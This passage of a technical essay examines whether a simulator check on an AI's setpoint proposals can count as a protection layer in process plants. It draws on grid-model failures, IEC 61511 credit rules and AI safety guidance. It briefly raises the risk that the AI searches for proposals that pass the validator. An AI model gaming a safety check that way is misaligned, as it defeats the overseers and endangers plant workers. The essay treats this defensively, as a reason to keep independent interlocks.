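NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has analysed ten large events of this kind. Its *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) puts the combined unexpected loss at more than 15,000 MW. Planning studies had not predicted the events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. About 10,000 MW was lost in events between 2020 and 2024, so the problem was not confined to the earliest plants.

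Some of the models lacked the protection that can disconnect the plant, so the simulated plant stayed connected when the real one could shut down. An inverter has to follow the timing of the grid's alternating voltage, and some inverters shut down if they appear to lose synchronization with it. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Report* (2023) found that about a quarter of the solar facilities surveyed used this protection with a threshold that made unnecessary shutdowns more likely. The simplified simulations used for large grids do not model this protection, and older versions of the more detailed simulations, which trace the voltage wave itself, generally left it out too.

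A simulation can also be wrong because of where it measures the voltage. The relevant standard sets the voltages a plant must withstand at its connection to the grid, but the plant's protection often acts on the voltage at the inverters, which can be much higher or lower during a disturbance. A plant can therefore satisfy the standard and still trip, and a simulator that compares only the connection voltage with the limit would miss the trip.

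Other models had the right parts but the wrong settings. NERC (2025) collected data on 150 plants and compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in simulation files. The table gives the percentage that matched:

| Setting | Owner's model file | Grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it cuts power when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
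| Voltage at which it enters low-voltage mode | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which it enters high-voltage mode | 52% | 37% |

The last two settings determine when a plant changes the current it feeds into the grid during a fault, which is when an accurate simulation matters most. For the low-voltage setting, the owners' files and the grid-wide model agreed in 69% of cases, but only 27% of the grid-wide values matched those in the field. Checking the files and the model only against each other would have made the data look much more accurate than they were.

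These percentages count mismatches but don't measure how much each one changes a simulation, and some may be harmless. The field values are also uncertain, because many owners did not have the information to hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants for it. In the 2023 survey, one owner reported no history of unwanted trips for equipment that NERC had already linked to past disturbances. But an owner who doesn't know a plant's settings would also have difficulty supplying an accurate model of it.

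In May 2025, NERC responded with a Level 3 alert, which needs its board's approval. NERC urged owners to test models against measurements from real equipment and to confirm that the model's settings match those on site before a plant enters full commercial operation. It also asked them to track firmware updates, which can reset a plant's controls to factory defaults. Owners and planners had to reply by 18 August 2025, but the alert carried no penalty for not following its recommendations. NERC was also working on mandatory standards, following an order from the federal energy regulator.

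### What the Iberian investigation found

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the causes as a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generators disconnecting, and does not include inaccurate simulation among them.

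ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists modelling, damping and monitoring as areas for improvement. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the recommendations include sharing dynamic grid models across continental Europe and saving a common snapshot of the grid straight after a major event, so that later simulations start from the same state. These are reasons to improve the models, but they don't establish that a faulty model misled the operators.

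Shortly before the blackout, operators in Spain and France reduced power exports and reconnected lines to calm two oscillations. This worked, but it also raised voltages, which at first stayed within the permitted range. Voltages later rose quickly, and protection systems began to disconnect generators. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, which exposed the remaining generators to even higher voltage. The operators' actions would have passed a simulation that tested only their effect on the oscillations.

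The panel also found that protection systems disconnected some generators at voltages lower than the rules required them to withstand. A simulator that assumed the required settings would have kept those generators connected for too long. Small rooftop solar systems, which operators mostly could not observe or control, also disconnected. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a screening method that models the protective relays. The method reproduced the mechanism on a test grid with 2,000 buses, but the validation compared it with other simulations.

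Speed would have been a problem even if the simulations had been accurate. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish electricity companies funded, reports more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Control-room simulations typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an operator or an event triggers them, so rapid switching can outpace them. The final collapse took less than 90 seconds. EPRI worked from reports published up to October 2025 and noted that none of them documented which simulation tools the Spanish control room had or how well those tools performed.

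### Which tests would have exposed the errors

The three North American cases need different tests because the errors were in different parts of the simulation:

| Case | Kind of error | Why it stayed hidden | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 outage | Wrong or missing controls, and wrong loads | Damping is hard to see until something disturbs the grid | Replay earlier disturbances and compare damping and frequency |
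| 2003 blackout | Wrong starting state | Line statuses did not reach the software, and staff thought it was running | Confirm line statuses with neighbours, and sound an alarm if a scheduled run is missed |
| Inverter events | Missing protections and wrong settings | Models often agreed with each other but not with the field | Inspect settings on site, and replay recorded faults at each plant |

General accuracy figures from calm operation would have missed much of this, and so would a wider safety margin. In 1996 the simulated swing died out, so engineers could not tell from the standard model that the grid was near a limit. In 2003 there were long periods with no prediction to add a margin to. Keeping more generation in reserve would help when solar plants disconnect unexpectedly, but engineers could not calculate how much reserve they needed from a model in which those plants stay connected.

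The tests also differ in when engineers can run them. Software can compare measured and calculated flows before every simulation, and staff can compare a plant's settings with its model file on any working day. Dynamic behaviour is harder to test because small disturbances reveal only part of it. In 1996, the direct-current line held its power constant at first, as the old model predicted, and began to swing only after voltages had fallen far enough for its converters to reach their limits. The old model might have passed a test that replayed a milder event.

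## What the check may count for among a plant's protection layers

Even a well-tested simulator will sometimes pass an unsafe action, so a plant's owner has to decide how much the other protections may rely on its check. If the check counts towards the plant's required safety, engineers can meet the same target with a less reliable automatic shutdown. If it doesn't, the other layers have to meet the target without it, and the check only reduces how often they have to act.

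### How process industries add up protection

Engineers in the process industries make such decisions with *layer of protection analysis*. They take one initiating event, estimate how often it happens, and multiply by the probability that each protection fails when needed:

accident frequency = initiating events per year × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ …

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump fails once in ten years. The operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm 10% of the time, and the trip and the relief valve each fail 1% of the time. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million per year. If that is more than the owner will tolerate, the plant needs another layer or a better one. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

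IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on its average probability of failing when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
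| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, advises against designing a single function to SIL 4, or even SIL 3 where avoidable. It prefers to combine separate layers.

A simulator with a false acceptance rate of 5% has a risk reduction factor of 20. This is within the range for SIL 1, but SIL 1 also requires a controlled process of design and testing, because failure probabilities describe random faults, such as a sticking relay, better than they describe design errors. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, defines a *systematic failure* as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, procedures or similar factors can remove. Many simulator errors are systematic, including the clean-coil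 assumption, so the 5% holds only for proposals and plant conditions like those in the test.

### The limit on ordinary control systems

Owners can also count protective functions in the ordinary control system, which does not have to meet IEC 61511, but the standard caps the risk reduction they may claim for each function at a factor of 10. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a member of the American committee on the subject since 1994, discussed these clauses in detail in January 2025.

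Marszal's main example is a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, a tube can overheat and burst. The safety instrumented system cuts off the fuel, but restarting the heater is slow and expensive. Many owners therefore program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first. An owner can credit this function with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10 if they document it, test it, protect it from tampering and control changes to it.

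No more than two elements of one accident scenario may depend on the control system. If a pump outside the control system fails, the owner may count two protective functions within the system. If a control loop caused the problem, the owner may count only one. Marszal supports the rule with fault-tree analysis, which tracks shared components. Two functions that share only a central processor can reduce risk by a combined factor of 100, but adding a third cannot raise the factor to 1,000, because a processor failure can disable all three.

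An AI that changes setpoints acts through the control system, so an assessor could reasonably treat its dangerous proposals as control-system failures. The owner could then count either the simulation check or the operator's response to a control-system alarm as a protection layer, but not both.

A second copy of the simulator would not help, because it would share every modelling error with the first. IEC 61511 likewise does not treat a standby controller as independent of the main one, because the two share firmware and other components, and the standby never takes over if the main controller's failure goes undetected.

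### A worked example with a shared sensor

Suppose an AI makes ten dangerous proposals a year and the check misses 5% of them, so 0.5 a year reach the plant. An independent trip fails 1% of the time. The frequency of unsafe actions that get past both is

10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

or once in 200 years. Now suppose a fifth of the check's misses come from a sensor fault that also disables the trip. For those misses, the trip's probability of failure is 100%:

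0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.104 a year

This is about once in ten years, or roughly twenty times as often. Making the trip's other failures ten times rarer would reduce the total only to 0.1004. Giving the trip its own sensor would remove most of the 0.1.

The check may also add less safety than the multiplication suggests, because multiplication overstates the risk when a trip has to act often. Without the check, ten dangerous actions a year would reach the trip. Multiplying these by the trip's 0.01 probability of failure gives 0.1 failures a year, twenty times the figure with an independent check. For functions needed more than once a year, IEC 61511 instead uses dangerous failures per hour.

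For example, suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and an annual test finds any fault. The trip is then out of action about 1% of the time. With ten dangerous actions a year, there are about 0.018 failures a year, rather than 1% of ten, or 0.1, because one of the actions usually exposes the fault before the test does. If the check cuts dangerous actions to 0.5 a year, there are about 0.004 failures a year. The check therefore makes failures about four times rarer, provided that engineers repair the trip after the first failure. The trip is still needed 20 times less often, which could save the owner many shutdowns.

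### What the check and the other layers may share

The sensor in the example is only one possible shared cause:

- Sensors: if both use a thermometer that reads 5 °C low, the rollout starts 5 °C too cool, and the 150 °C trip does not act until the reactor is really at 155 °C.
- Design assumptions: engineers may have assumed that only one pump fails at a time, both when they sized the relief valve and when they chose which faults to simulate.
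- Engineering data: the simulator and the emergency cooling design may use the same laboratory figure for the heat of reaction. If it is too low, the rollout looks safe and the emergency cooling is too weak.
- The model used to set the limits: engineers may have chosen 150 °C because a detailed simulator showed that the reaction was still controllable there. If the fast simulator is a simplified copy, it repeats any error in that result.

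The last cause is easy to overlook because the trip can work perfectly and still act too late. Similarly, the minimum allowed voltage in Ohio in 2003 was too low to be safe, however good the simulation was.

Separate equipment can also fail together. In Marszal's example, two flow sensors have their own connections to one pipe, but the same dirty liquid can plug both. A single bypass switch can disable several protections. IEC 61511 requires engineers to assess how independent, physically separate and different from one another the layers are, and which common causes could defeat them, including causes shared with the control system.

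To find errors that would make both the simulation check and the trip logic fail, engineers could insert errors, such as a low thermometer reading or a wrong heat of reaction, one at a time into a detailed plant model and run the fast check and the trip logic together. Because the detailed model can be wrong too, the heat of reaction and the trip limit also need evidence from experiments or plant data.

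### Version control and retesting

Evidence that a simulator is accurate applies only to one version of the simulator and one configuration of the plant, so a new cooling coil or a changed interlock limit can invalidate that evidence even if the code stays the same. Process plants already review equipment changes through a procedure called *management of change*, which should also cover the simulator.

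The owner would record the simulator's code, parameters, time step and margin as one numbered version, linked to the equipment and control settings it represents. Any change to that version, the equipment or the settings would suspend automatic approvals for the affected actions. Engineers would then update the simulator, replay the recorded runs that still apply, collect new runs for the altered equipment and recalculate the margin. Each check should log the version it used so that investigators can reproduce a wrong result.

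A digital twin that re-estimates its own parameters makes this harder. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. Engineers can test a range of parameter values in advance and let the twin adjust its parameters only within that range. An estimate outside the range, such as an unusually low figure for the cooling coil, should also prompt an inspection of the coil.

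Changing the language model can change the check's false acceptance rate even if the simulator stays the same, because the new model may propose different actions. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the model's version, logging it with every decision, and replaying recorded faults whenever the model changes. The new model passes if the validator accepts its proposals. That test can't be used for a new simulator, because the validator's result would depend on the simulator being tested. The replay has to compare the new simulator's predictions with what the plant did.

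### What official guidance says

TR 5469 gives developers information but sets no binding requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and some explicitly forbid it. It classifies uses of AI by whether existing safety standards can be applied to the technology and by how much the AI influences safety. The standards can be applied fully to Class I and partly to Class II, but cannot be applied to Class III with known techniques. Influence ranges from level A1, where the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to level D, where it has no effect on the safety function.

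*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) gives an example of level D. Its AI is meant for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. After a leak, the AI estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings and forecasts within seconds how the gas will spread, which takes hours to calculate in a detailed fluid simulation. Operators can use the forecast to act early. Whatever the AI predicts, a conventional shutdown system triggers automatically when the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration.

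The forecaster and the shutdown system may use the same sensors. This is easier to accept at level D because nobody counts the forecast as protection, so a shared sensor fault can't invalidate a claim that it protects the plant. The shutdown system still needs sensors reliable enough for its own task. Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts on published data from an open-ended channel, not on a ship.

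TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts, is the successor to TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI as a tool for designing safety functions. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the standard as under development.

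Government guidance, which is voluntary, is more restrictive about language models. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partner agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They also want plants' existing safety procedures to cover the ways an AI system can fail.

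The principles apply clearly to a language model that proposes a feed increase and to a learned surrogate that checks it, but less clearly to a physics-based simulator. The agencies do say the principles may also suit other automation. A second document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), covers AI agents in general. Written by six agencies, it advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong, keep continuous oversight and consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks. NSA (2026), one of the six, also presents it as guidance for critical infrastructure.

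Regulators are still working out how to assess such systems. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, has proposed adapting established methods, such as layer of protection analysis, to industrial AI (HSE, 2025), but it made the proposal in a presentation and noted that the slides did not necessarily reflect its policy. HSE has also examined AI in process safety with support from the UK's AI Security Institute, and it plans to work on regulation, guidance and standards in 2026/27.

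### Whether the check should earn credit

One position is that the check should receive no formal credit and serve only to reduce demands on the trips. The simulator's errors are largely systematic and often worst during faults, when a dangerous proposal can do the most harm. The false acceptance rate also depends on the AI, which may change or may search for proposals that pass. If engineers install a weaker trip because they trust the check, a simulator error can leave the plant less safe than it would have been with the original trip alone.

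Many of the demands on the trip may also be new. If the operators the AI replaces would have made fewer than 0.5 dangerous changes a year, the AI puts more demands on the trip than they would have, even with its check. An assessment should list the AI's dangerous proposals as initiating events and subtract any upsets that the AI prevents, instead of treating the check as a pure gain. Vyas and Mercangöz's *OperAItor* follows the no-credit arrangement, with interlocks that work independently of the AI and its validator.

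The other position is that a verified simulator with strict bounds on its use could earn some credit. An ordinary control system can already earn a factor of 10 without being built to the safety standard, so it would be inconsistent to refuse any credit to a simulator with better evidence behind it. TR 5469 offers some support. Where a known scientific relationship governs a process, it expects a transparent and sufficiently complete model that engineers can show is compatible with safety requirements. It considers this hard when no such scientific model exists. On that reasoning, a fixed physics-based simulator of one reactor has a much better case for credit than a neural network trained on plant records.

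To count as a tenfold risk reduction, the check must miss no more than 10% of dangerous cases, counted per decision rather than per proposal. The 18.5% miss rate calculated earlier for four independent attempts reduces risk by a factor of only about five, so the owner would have to allow fewer attempts or widen the margin. The check would also have to refuse any action outside its tested conditions.

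Independence is harder to establish. In the worked example, a claimed factor of 10 for the check and 100 for the trip means at most 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 failures a year. The check actually misses only 5%, rather than the 10% its claimed factor allows, so the claim still holds if some misses share a cause with a failure of the trip, up to about 1% of them.

Operating experience could not confirm such a small share, because showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% would take 299 misses with no shared cause, or about 600 years at 0.5 misses a year. The case for credit therefore has to come from the design, with separate sensors for the trip and a trip limit based on evidence other than the simulator's own model. A check that starts its rollouts from the trip's thermometer reading should get no credit, however accurate its predictions.
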